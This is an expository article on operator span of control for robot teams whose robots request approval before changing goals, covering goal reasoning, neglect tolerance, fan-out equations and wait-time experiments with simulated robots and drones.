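# How many robots one operator can supervise when the robots must ask before changing goals

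## One operator, many robots, and requests to change goals

A long-standing practical problem in human-robot interaction is how many robots one person can supervise. That number depends on how much the robots can do alone and how often they need a decision from the person. Robots that must get permission before changing goals need these decisions more often.

Suppose one operator supervises six ground robots searching a factory after an earthquake. Each robot has its own sector to map and can get around rubble without help. The robot in sector four detects a patch of heat behind a wall just outside its sector. Its software ranks a possible survivor above the rooms still to map, so it asks the operator to let it leave the sector and investigate. The operator has to study the thermal image, check whether another robot is closer and decide which robot will cover the unsearched rooms. Before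 the operator has finished, the robot in sector one reports a stairwell missing from the plans and asks to leave its own sector to explore it.

Search teams have usually had more than one person per robot. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes rescue robots that two or more people manage together, where each person has a special role. Putting one person in charge of six robots makes sense only if the robots do most of the work themselves.

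### Supervisory control

The factory search is a case of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes now and then while machines carry out the work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes the supervisor's role as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. One supervisor can serve many automated subsystems in this way, which the report calls "fanning out". It also warns that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even when they are all on the screen.

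When automation handles the steering, the operator still does the higher-level planning and changes goals. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of unmanned aerial vehicles (drones), contrast this supervisory work with manual flying. They argue that people can switch quickly between supervisory problems but can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive close together form a queue. In their example, two robots need help at nearly the same moment, and the second waits until the operator has dealt with the first. In the factory, if the heat patch takes 90 seconds to judge and the stairwell message arrives 30 seconds into that, the robot in sector one waits a minute before anyone looks at its request.

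A long record of experiments supports the claim that people make decisions one at a time, and *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence. The researchers scanned the brains of 26 people as they did two tasks that used different senses and different muscles. In one, people heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position; in the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching button. When the second signal came 1.5 seconds after the first, people answered it in about 1.07 seconds, no slower than when they did that task alone. When the gap was 0.3 seconds, the second answer took about 1.61 seconds, while the first hardly slowed. The scans showed that sensory areas processed both signals largely in parallel, but a network of frontal and parietal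 areas used for many kinds of demanding tasks processed them one after the other.

A rival to the strict one-at-a-time rule, called capacity sharing, holds that both decisions advance together and share a limited mental capacity. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, Den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) reanalysed brain recordings from 24 people doing a similar pair of tasks. They found that the order of mental steps varied across trials and people, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bottleneck. They also note, from earlier work, that practice shortens the delay without removing it.

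The dispute probably matters less to robot operators than to psychologists. An operator who splits a fixed capacity between two reviews finishes both late and clears no more per hour than one who does them in turn. A half-second delay would not trouble a rescue team, but the wait grows with the length of the decision ahead in the queue. Choosing a button takes about a second, and judging a thermal image takes far longer.

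### How a robot comes to propose a new goal

Classical planning software could not have produced the message from sector four. It works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, but it cannot change the goal. Goal reasoning, a line of work within symbolic AI (the branch that represents situations as explicit logical statements), lets software change its goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a simple model of goal reasoning, called goal-driven autonomy, and an agent, ARTUE, tested in a Navy training simulation.

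Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, set the model out as a cycle of four steps. The planner first supplies a plan together with expectations, meaning the facts that ought to hold as the plan unfolds. Applied to the factory, the cycle then runs as follows:

1. Discrepancy detection: the software compares its observations with its expectations. The plan predicted a cold wall, and the camera shows a warm one.
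2. Explanation: it generates a possible cause. The heat could come from a person, or from a pipe.
3. Goal formulation: given the discrepancy and the explanation, it may create new goals, such as getting close enough to confirm that someone is there.
4. Goal selection: it picks the goal to pursue next, and the planner draws up a plan for it.

Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate the choice with a naval convoy whose escort spots an unknown contact. The agent could abort the delivery and send the ships back to port, or hold the convoy while escorts go to identify the contact.

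No step in the cycle requires a person's approval. An approval request is a robot's message asking the operator to accept or reject a proposed goal change. It fits most naturally into the fourth step, because by then the software has a candidate goal and an explanation for it. The software can send both to the operator and wait for an answer before adopting the goal. The explanation is worth including because without it the operator would have to work out from raw sensor data why the robot proposed to leave.

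*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes an agent that ran the cycle with no operator to ask. Aha's group installed the agent on a small underwater robot in Chesapeake Bay and gave it an area to survey while a simulated surface vessel crossed the area. The agent registered the vessel's engine noise as a discrepancy, attributed it to a nearby contact, and continued the survey. When it detected sonar pings, it inferred the presence of a hostile vessel, moved to a safe point, and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. The robot responded correctly in all six trials in the water, as the agent had in 25 simulated trials. The scenarios were simple, the conditions were calm, and rules written beforehand specified which goal a ping should trigger.

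Aha explains why a robot would need this ability. If an operator is always available, the operator can control the robot continuously, and it has little need to direct itself. Goal reasoning is for settings such as the deep sea, where a vehicle may be out of contact for weeks. An approval rule works against that purpose because it makes a robot built to cope with an absent operator depend on a present one. The reason to accept this drawback is that the robot's explanation may be wrong. The warm wall may hide a pipe, and the robot would then have left several rooms unsearched for no benefit.

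How often the messages come depends heavily on what the software treats as a discrepancy. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues point out in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* that many anomalies are harmless and call for no new goal. Aha's group also built an agent to fly drones alongside a human pilot in simulated air combat. With its full set of discrepancy checks, the agent changed goals about five times as often as a stripped-down version that checked only for incoming missiles. The fuller version also won more of its simulated battles, so the extra goal changes were not simply noise. If each change had needed the pilot's agreement, the pilot would have faced about five times as many requests.

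### Goal changes and route changes

A goal change gives the robot something different to achieve, such as a new target, task or destination, while a route change gives it a new way to achieve the same goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues represent a goal *g* as a set of facts that must be true, and a plan *π* as a sequence of actions leading from the current state to one where they are true. A robot that goes around a blocked corridor replaces *π* and keeps *g*. If it leaves its sector for a possible survivor, it replaces *g* and therefore needs a new *π*. Replanning and plan repair, two standard ways of recovering from a failed plan, change only *π*.

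Software can try changing the plan before changing the goal. For some discrepancies, Aha's air-combat agent looks for another plan that serves its current goal and formulates a new goal only if it finds none. A search robot built the same way would look for a way around rubble in a corridor without asking the operator.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, place the two kinds of change in different layers of control. An inner loop keeps the aircraft flying. A navigation loop around it handles routes, timing and no-fly zones, and an outer loop manages the mission. They argue that for one person to run many aircraft, automation has to take over flying and routine navigation so that the operator can work in the outer loop. They thought the outer loop needed judgment and abstract reasoning that automation generally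 could not provide. Aha's agents have since taken over part of that work, but an approval rule leaves final decisions about goals to the operator.

Whether a detour changes the robot's goal or only its route depends on how the assignment is worded. A robot told to "map sector four" would change its goal by detouring to the possible survivor, but one told to "find as many survivors as you can, and map what you can in the time" would change only its route. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention search-and-rescue research that used goals of the second sort because nobody knew beforehand how many survivors a building held. A broader goal produces fewer approval requests, but only because the operator has already delegated some of the decisions those requests would have covered. When counting requests, it is sensible to treat whatever the operator assigned as the goal.

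### Consent and exception

An operator can hold authority over goal changes in two ways. In the first, management by consent, the machine proposes a change and acts only after the operator agrees. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a control system for combat drones in which the software proposes a plan, including target assignments, and the operator accepts it, rejects it or submits an alternative. If a robot stops useful work while it waits for an answer, its message is a blocking request. The robot in sector four might avoid blocking by mapping nearby rooms while it waits.

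Under management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. The US Army's Patriot missile system worked this way in the Iraq war, giving operators roughly 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Nobody used the veto. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had too little training on a very complex system.

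Cummings and colleagues see a danger in each arrangement. Management by consent involves the operator in every decision, which can overload someone supervising several vehicles. Management by exception keeps the work moving when the operator is busy, but it counts a proposal as approved even if the operator never looked at it. It also saves less attention than it appears to, because an operator who means to use the veto properly must still read each proposal before time runs out.

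### Span of control

Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term "supervisory control" to the likeness between a manager with a staff and an operator with automated subsystems. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Management writers had long asked how many subordinates one superior can direct, a number known as the span of control. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton put it at "from three to six other brains". He also described a politician in charge of munitions who gave seventeen deputies direct access to himself and "nearly died of overwork through holding up the work of others". The robots in sectors one and four pose much the same problem when they wait for one operator's decisions.

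Hamilton's remarks survive in a chapter by V. A. Graicunas that Gulick and Urwick (1937) included in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas tried to give the rule of thumb a mathematical basis. He argued that a manager has to keep track of each subordinate individually, how each behaves in every possible group, and what each thinks of the others. By his fullest count, *n* subordinates create *n*(2ⁿ/2 + *n* − 1) relationships. Four subordinates create 44 and five create 100, so adding a fifth increases the workforce by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. He concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and more probably four. The formula weights every relationship equally, an assumption Graicunas considered cautious and made for lack of a better one.

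He made an exception for routine work in which subordinates have little to do with one another, and independent robots fit that exception. By his count, twelve people in close contact would create 24,708 relationships, while twelve robots mapping separate sectors create twelve. That is one reason to expect an operator to manage more robots than a manager can manage department heads. Goal changes reduce this advantage. When a robot leaves its sector, the rooms it hasn't searched affect its neighbours' work, so the operator has to think about several robots to answer one request.

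Robots also differ from human deputies in what they may decide. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz draw on a distinction between self-sufficiency, an agent's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A good deputy has a fair amount of both, and would probably act first on finding a survivor and report afterwards. A search robot under an approval rule may be just as self-sufficient, but it has to wait for an answer. Goodrich and colleagues use the term "social contract" for the algorithms that determine whether the human or the robot may start, carry out or end a task, and an approval rule is part of such a contract.

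Span of control later fell out of favour as a research subject. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, attribute the decline partly to the many factors that affect span of control, which left the concept imprecise and hard to study. Robots are easier to measure because a computer can log when each one needs attention and how long the operator spends on it. Researchers have used such timings to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run effectively at once. They base the estimate on the length of each interaction and on neglect time, which is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level.

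Operators have to fit approval requests into the same working time as every other interaction, and the requests can arrive faster than operators can answer them. This happened to a robotaxi company in December 2025, when its remote staff fell behind on confirmation requests from its cars. How much of an operator's attention do approvals take, and at what number of robots or rate of requests does the operator stop keeping up?

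## Neglect tolerance and the fan-out equation

The method of estimating fan-out from neglect time and interaction time comes from Brigham Young University. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) sought measures that would guide a designer. The time a team takes to finish a search shows how good the team is, but it doesn't show whether to improve the robots or the operator's screen. Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring how much of the operator's attention each robot takes and how long the robot can then work without it.

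### The neglect curve

The method starts from a robot's current effectiveness, which for a robot driving to a target might be the speed at which it approaches the target. The robot's neglect curve plots this effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to the robot. The curve starts high and falls. The more slowly it falls, the greater the robot's neglect tolerance.

Olsen and Goodrich explain the shape of the curve with a simple robot. It takes a compass direction and a distance from the operator, drives off, and stops when it has covered the distance or met an obstacle. On a single trip, its effectiveness stays at full speed until it stops, then drops to zero. The average over many trips declines gradually because some trips end early at an obstacle and others run their full length. For this robot, a point halfway down the curve means that about half the trips have ended,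 not that the robot is moving at half speed.

Neglect time is how long the curve takes to drop below the lowest effectiveness the designer will accept. That threshold is a judgment about the task, so the same robot has a longer neglect time if its owners tolerate worse performance. Closer obstacles shorten neglect time because the robot stops sooner, but a larger map has no effect if the obstacles are equally dense. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but this doesn't finish the search any sooner.

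In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) measured how performance changed with neglect time as 32 students guided simulated robots through mazes. The students had to leave each robot alone for up to 40 seconds while they served a second robot or did arithmetic. When they steered by joystick, performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because they let go of the joystick to use the mouse. Performance declined gradually for robots that could carry out an instruction for the next junction or follow a chain of waypoints. These robots did worse in more complex mazes. The data were noisy, but the curves had roughly the expected shape.

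A robot's current effectiveness may not predict how well it will do on the whole task. For example, a robot may be moving toward its target at full speed but heading into a dead end that it will have to back out of. An operator who sees the dead end will step in well before the robot's neglect time is up.

### From neglect time to fan-out

Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a robot to restore acceptable performance. Each robot goes through a repeating cycle of interaction and neglect, and three quantities follow from the lengths of the two periods:

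- robot attention demand = IT/(IT + NT), the share of the operator's time that one robot takes
- free time = 1 − robot attention demand, the share left for everything else
- fan-out = 1/robot attention demand = (NT + IT)/IT, the number of such robots that fit into the operator's time

Suppose each factory robot can map for 9 minutes before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the operator needs 1 minute to set it right. One robot's attention demand is then 1/10, which leaves the operator free 90% of the time, and fan-out is 10. The operator spends the first minute on robot one, the second on robot two, and so on up to robot ten. At the end of the tenth minute, robot one has been alone for 9 minutes, and the operator goes back to it. With an eleventh robot, robot one would be alone for 10 minutes and would perform unacceptably for the last one.

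The basic fan-out equation holds only if each robot needs attention just as the operator becomes free. Later versions add the time a robot waits when two need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell describe the basic equation as a theoretical upper bound for identical, independent vehicles.

In the example, doubling neglect time to 18 minutes or halving interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out to 19. Olsen and Goodrich advise interface designers to work on interaction time, since neglect time depends mainly on what the robot can do. Lengthening neglect time can also lengthen interaction time. They imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic, which might run unattended for much longer, but the orders could take so long to write that the operator ends up worse off. If neglect time rose to 18 minutes and interaction time to 4 minutes, fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5.

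### Activity time and the "plus one"

The same formula can also be written as fan-out = NT/IT + 1. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first works on its own, and the added 1 counts the first robot. In the factory, the operator can fit nine interactions with other robots into robot one's 9 minutes.

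Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which is how long a robot works effectively between one command and the next command or stop. Their version is:

fan-out = AT/IT, where AT = O·IT + NT

O is the overlap, the share of interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, so its O is about 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. Its AT is therefore hardly longer than its IT, and one person can drive only one car. A manufacturing robot does nothing during a day of set-up (O = 0) and then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very high.

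Putting the second equation into the first gives fan-out = NT/IT + O. If the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the result is the same as in the 2003 formula. If the robot stands still throughout, O is 0 and the result is one lower, so the factory's fan-out is 9 instead of 10. The operator in the timetable still has ten robots, which is the number the 2003 formula gives, but one is always idle while the operator deals with it, and the 2004 formula counts only the robots at work. The difference is trivial at a fan-out of 50 but large at a fan-out of 2. It also matters for approvals, because reviewing a blocking request is an interaction with zero overlap.

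Olsen and Wood changed to activity time because their measurements of neglect time were consistently too long to fit the equation. They had put a simulated robot at a random place, given it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. But videotapes showed that operators redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and often set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones. (*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since split neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can.) Activity time allows for both habits because the clock stops whenever the operator gives a new command. But it describes the robot and its user together, so the same robot looks less capable with a nervous operator.

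Researchers still use the ratio. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, describes it as the measure of how many drones one person can control. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, inverts the ratio to estimate utilisation, the share of working time the operator is busy. It multiplies the number of robots by the intervention time each needs and divides by the time each runs. In a test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in a run of 1,365 seconds, so ten would occupy about 31% of an operator's time. In a disk task, one robot needed 21 seconds in 2,472, so ten would occupy 8.5%, and one operator could supervise 117 robots at 100% utilisation. These are extrapolations from a single robot, and the paper cautions that an average does not limit how many alerts arrive at once.

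### What happens during an interaction

The figure of 117 is hard to believe, partly because interaction time would probably not stay at 21 seconds. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

1. Monitoring and selection: the operator looks over all the robots and decides which one needs attention next.
2. Context switching: the operator recalls what that robot was doing and finds out what has gone wrong.
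3. Problem solving: the operator works out what the robot should do.
4. Command expression: the operator enters the instruction.

Ordinary desktop software generally involves only the last two. The first two get longer as the team grows, because the operator has more robots to look over and more situations to keep in mind.

Olsen and Goodrich discuss three ways to handle selection. Software can present the robots in strict rotation, which requires no effort from the operator but may show the wrong robot, just as a security guard whose monitor cycles through the cameras may be looking at an empty corridor during a break-in. The operator can choose from an overview of all the robots, which gives better choices but takes longer. Or software can rank the robots by need and present the neediest. A bad ranking may be worse than rotation. For example, if the software ranks robots by lack of progress,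 it will keep presenting one with a broken wheel that the operator should abandon.

Operators still have to switch context when the system selects a robot for them, and the switch may take longer because they don't know why it chose that robot. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. Problem solving depends much more on the difficulty of the task and the intelligence of the robot than on the size of the team. Command expression is usually a small part of interaction time, but it takes longer when the operator has to translate an intended movement, such as going round a tree, into control settings.

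The fan-out estimate can be far too high if interaction time grows with the size of the team. Suppose neglect time is 9 minutes and each interaction takes 30 seconds plus 3 seconds for every robot in the team. A designer who times the operator with a single robot measures 33 seconds and calculates a fan-out of 17. But with 17 robots, each interaction takes 81 seconds, and the operator falls behind. The operator can keep up with at most ten robots, at which point each interaction takes a minute.

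### Measuring fan-out

Most of an interaction happens in the operator's head. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, note that timing it would require knowing what the operator is thinking. Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out and activity time and calculated interaction time from them.

They describe two ways to measure fan-out. The first is to increase the team size until performance stops improving. Robots added beyond that point don't help, and may reduce performance if they still demand attention. This method measures the benefit in actual work done, but it takes many trials at every team size, and a realistic task lasts from 20 minutes to several hours. The quicker way is to give the operator far more robots than anyone could use, count the working ones at regular intervals, and take the average. The result is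 only an estimate, because the surplus robots also burden the operator.

Either measurement comes out too low if the task runs out of work for more robots before the operator runs out of attention. This problem is called task saturation. For example, a search for two targets never needs more than two robots. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner of a maze, and the corner was too crowded to get many of them moving. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots around the edge of the maze. They also hid the parts no robot had visited, because driving to visible targets was too little work to keep many robots busy.

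### The maze races

The game in these trials was a search in which robots had to touch every target in a randomly generated maze. The player directed each robot by dragging a marker to where it should go. Three types of simulated robot shared this interface. The simple robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. The bounce robot bounced off obstacles and carried on as long as it could get closer to its marker, but got stuck in dead ends. The planning robot could sense obstacles within a fixed radius and plot the shortest way round them, so only larger dead ends trapped it.

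Some of the students Olsen and Wood paid to play alone didn't try very hard, so the researchers turned the trials into races. Eight people sat in one room at identical workstations and competed for cash prizes. Each ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets: two with simple robots, three with bounce robots and three with planning robots, for a total of 64 runs. The first competition had an obstacle density of 35%, and the second had 22%.

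| Robot type | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes both raised fan-out. Players kept one or two simple robots moving at a time, and about nine robots that could plan in the emptier maze.

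The last column is not a measurement. Olsen and Wood computed interaction effort as AT/FO, which is the fan-out equation solved for interaction time, and they treated it as a number without units. It would satisfy the equation whatever the players did, so its size proves nothing. The test is whether it stays constant. All three robots had the same interface, so if the interface determines interaction time and the equation is right, all three should give the same effort. Within each competition, the differences between robot types were not statistically significant. (The column differs slightly from the quotient of the two before it, presumably because of averaging over runs.)

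The computed effort equals the average gap between commands. Each spell of activity begins with a command, so the average number of active robots is the number of commands times the mean activity time, divided by the length of the race. Dividing the mean activity time by that average leaves the length of the race divided by the number of commands. In the races, then, players gave commands at much the same pace whichever robots they had, about one every three seconds if the times are in seconds. This gap is a fair measure of interaction time if the player is busy throughout, but it is too long if the player is bored or has run out of useful things for the robots to do. The prizes and the spread-out starting positions were therefore needed to keep players busy.

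The races are fairly weak evidence that effort is constant. Each competition had only eight players, so a real difference could easily go undetected. In the second competition, which used the emptier maze, effort was 26% higher for bounce robots than for planning robots, but the difference was not significant. A third competition repeated the first on a display of 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200, so that players had to scroll. Effort rose by 25% for bounce robots, 26% for planning robots and 46% for simple ones. Olsen and Wood concluded that interaction effort can be used to detect an inferior interface. They are probably right, since effort rose for all three types of robot, but two of the increases are no bigger than the difference that was not significant in the second competition.

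The small screen also produced a clear failure. Effort was statistically indistinguishable for bounce robots (3.47) and planning robots (3.63), but it was 4.48 for simple robots. Fan-out for the simple robots was 1.12, so players were steering a single robot almost continuously, entering commands and doing very little planning. Olsen and Wood inferred that the nature of the interaction changes when fan-out is very low, and the effort changes with it.

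A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. A faster robot meets an obstacle sooner, which shortens its activity time without changing its intelligence or interface. Raising the speed of bounce robots from 3 to 15 cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, which is consistent with the equation. But effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, when it should have stayed level. Olsen and Wood attribute the fall to monitoring and context switching, since a player with fewer active robots has fewer to monitor and remember. With simple robots, effort was about 3.1 at the two lower speeds and 3.67 at the highest. Fan-out at the highest speed was 0.89, meaning that players couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

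The explanation for the bounce robots is plausible, but it doesn't fit the second competition well. Players there had about nine planning robots active and should have spent the most time monitoring, yet the effort was the lowest in the table. Olsen and Wood also suggest that smarter robots take over some of the player's problem solving, which could offset the extra monitoring. If so, effort stayed level because the two changes happened to balance, and they may not when the operator has to approve the robots' decisions.

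### Mixed teams and predictions

Olsen and Wood's method needs a whole team of robots, but Crandall and colleagues estimated neglect time and interaction time for individual robots by forcing the operator to look away from them. Crandall and Goodrich describe the procedure in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*. Forty people guided simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. In most sessions, they could attend to a robot for as long as they thought necessary before pressing a button. The computer then kept them away from that robot for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, while they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The software logged each robot's performance, defined as its progress towards the goal divided by the best progress possible.

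The logs yield two curves, one for the decline in performance during neglect and one for its recovery after the operator returns. Recovery doesn't begin at once because the operator first has to work out what the robot is doing, and performance may keep falling until then. In mazes of moderate complexity, robots following a chain of waypoints were still at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots told only what to do at the next junction were at or near zero.

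Crandall and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between interactions. The waypoint method again tolerated neglect better, but this time junction-by-junction control reached higher performance. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints. A designer who relies on neglect times from a simulator may therefore choose the wrong kind of robot to field.

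A designer can use these measurements to check whether one person could run a team of different robots. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) allows only teams whose robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1. The 2005 study requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with the rest of the team. For identical robots, both tests give the same limit as the fan-out formula.

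For mixed teams, the two tests can give different results. An operator might supervise one of the factory robots, with its 9 minutes of neglect and 1 of interaction, and a second machine that runs for an hour and then needs 10 minutes of attention. The attention demands are 0.10 and 0.14, so the operator is free about three-quarters of the time. But while the operator spends 10 minutes on the second machine, the first robot exceeds its 9-minute limit. One long interaction can cause this even when the average workload is low, and a long review of an approval request would have the same effect.

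The same curves can predict how well a team will perform. Setting a higher threshold for a robot generally improves its average performance but shortens its neglect time, so it takes more of the operator's attention. The method picks the combination of thresholds with the best total performance among those that pass the feasibility test. In the 2003 data, however, a robot's performance peaked at a certain level of attention and declined beyond it.

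To test the method, Crandall and colleagues first took measurements from 13 people using two kinds of robot. One needed an instruction at each junction, and the other found its own way to a place the operator marked. The researchers then predicted how long each possible mix of three robots would take to collect nine goals in mazes of three levels of complexity. A separate group of 24 people ran the actual teams. Predicted and actual times were close in the simplest mazes. The mixes ranked almost exactly as predicted, and teams with more self-guiding robots were generally faster. Each combination had only 9 to 15 runs, so the exact times deserve less weight than the ranking.

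In the more complex mazes, teams with two or three junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. The model's predictions showed that these teams were overloaded, since two robots were expected to do as well as three, but the model assumed independent robots. In fact, any robot could collect any goal, so overloaded operators parked robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the others. An operator whose robots each have their own sector to search could not do this without leaving sectors unsearched.

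## Waiting time and the operator's workload ceiling

In the timetable that gives the factory operator ten robots, each robot needs attention just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, two robots would sometimes need help at once, or one would stop without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell added the resulting delays to the fan-out equation, which reduced the number of robots it allows.

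### Queues, decisions and unnoticed robots

A robot that needs help can lose time in three ways. It may queue while the operator deals with another robot. When its turn comes, it waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do. It may also wait seconds or minutes before the operator notices that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute these unnoticed waits to a loss of situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People lose it when they are overworked or bored.

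The wait during the decision is already part of interaction time. The other two make up the wait time (WT) in the revised equation:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The factory robots have a neglect time of 9 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, so their fan-out is 10 if they never wait for the operator. An average wait of 75 seconds reduces fan-out to 9/2.25 + 1 = 5, and a two-minute wait reduces it to 4. These short waits have a large effect because the equation adds them to an interaction time of only one minute.

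This makes sense for unnoticed waits if the operator does nothing useful in the meantime. It makes less sense for queues, because while robot two waits, the operator is helping robot one, and the equation already counts that time as robot one's interaction time. An operator could therefore have time for more robots than the equation allows. Waits also grow with the size of the team, so an average wait measured with four robots is too low for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the equation only as a more conservative upper limit than the original, not as the exact number of vehicles a person can control.

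### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator rerouted them when plans changed, made sure they attacked each target within a set time window, and answered commanders' questions in a chat box. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

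Twelve people took part, nine of them reserve officer trainees or serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in the field. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions with 19 initial targets. In one session, seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a system failure, forced the operator to replan. The other had 13 such events, some in groups of two or three within a minute. The simulation ran at about four times real speed.

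The researchers gave each participant one of four levels of decision support:

- Manual: a text table of target times and expected arrival times, with a column showing the next action due.
- Passive: the same information as a colour-coded timeline for each drone, reaching 15 minutes ahead.
- Active: the timeline, plus software that highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended a change to the schedule.
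- Super active: the timeline, plus software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This was management by exception.

At the first three levels, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. The next table gives the mean waits, each type's share of all waiting, and its correlation with a performance score that rewarded correct strikes and penalised mistakes. Each share for the decision is 100% minus the other two shares.

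| Where the drone waited | Mean wait | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the decision | 81.5 s | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |
| In the queue | 35.0 s | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Unnoticed | 263.7 s | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

The means are probably totals for a whole session rather than lengths of single waits, because they are in roughly the same proportions as the shares. If so, an average session included more than four minutes in which a drone needed help and the operator was idle. The software counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with another task. A typical case was a drone circling over its target because the operator had forgotten to fire.

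In the busier session, drones spent significantly longer waiting in the queue and waiting unnoticed, but operators did not take significantly longer to make decisions. Using the waits from that session, Cummings and Mitchell calculated capacities 36% lower than the original equation gave at the super active level of support, and up to 67% lower at other levels. When operators no longer handled arming and firing, their interactions were shorter, but they still overlooked drones that needed a new route.

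These percentages compare the results of two equations. Every participant had four drones in every session, so the experiment did not test whether people fail at the numbers of drones the revised equation predicts.

Unnoticed waits correlate strongly with poor scores partly because some errors count toward both measures. If an operator forgets to fire, the delay adds to the unnoticed wait and the missed target lowers the score. Flying a drone into a threat area also affects both. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much performance would improve if operators noticed problems sooner.

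Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there will be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person must keep track of events. Such a limit is likely, but a study of 12 people with two hours' training cannot establish how low it is. Mitchell and colleagues expected more training and a better interface to reduce the unnoticed waits, but thought these waits would remain the largest part of the total waiting time.

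### How recommendations lengthened the queues

The active level was supposed to help operators avoid periods of overload, but in the busier session it produced the lowest scores and the longest unnoticed waits. Its queues were as long as those at the manual level.

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. The problem involved a button for requesting a later attack time. The chance of approval was nearly 100% 15 minutes ahead and fell to zero as the deadline approached. Each request took five seconds to answer, and the operator could not make another in the meantime. The designers meant people to use the button sparingly, but the active display kept drawing attention to possible bottlenecks and recommending delays to clear them.

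They were unlikely to succeed. The software dealt with one conflict at a time, so accepting its recommendation could create a new conflict later. A delay at one target also changed the drone's arrival times at later targets. The predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but under pressure operators treated them all as equally likely. Some kept asking for a delay until the last possible moment, when they had almost no chance of getting it.

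While operators worked on the timeline, they neglected the map, and some drones flew through threat areas. Several long queues then formed late in the session, when difficult replans came due together. People with the plain table used the button only when they were about to miss a deadline, and they scored about as well overall as those with the passive timeline.

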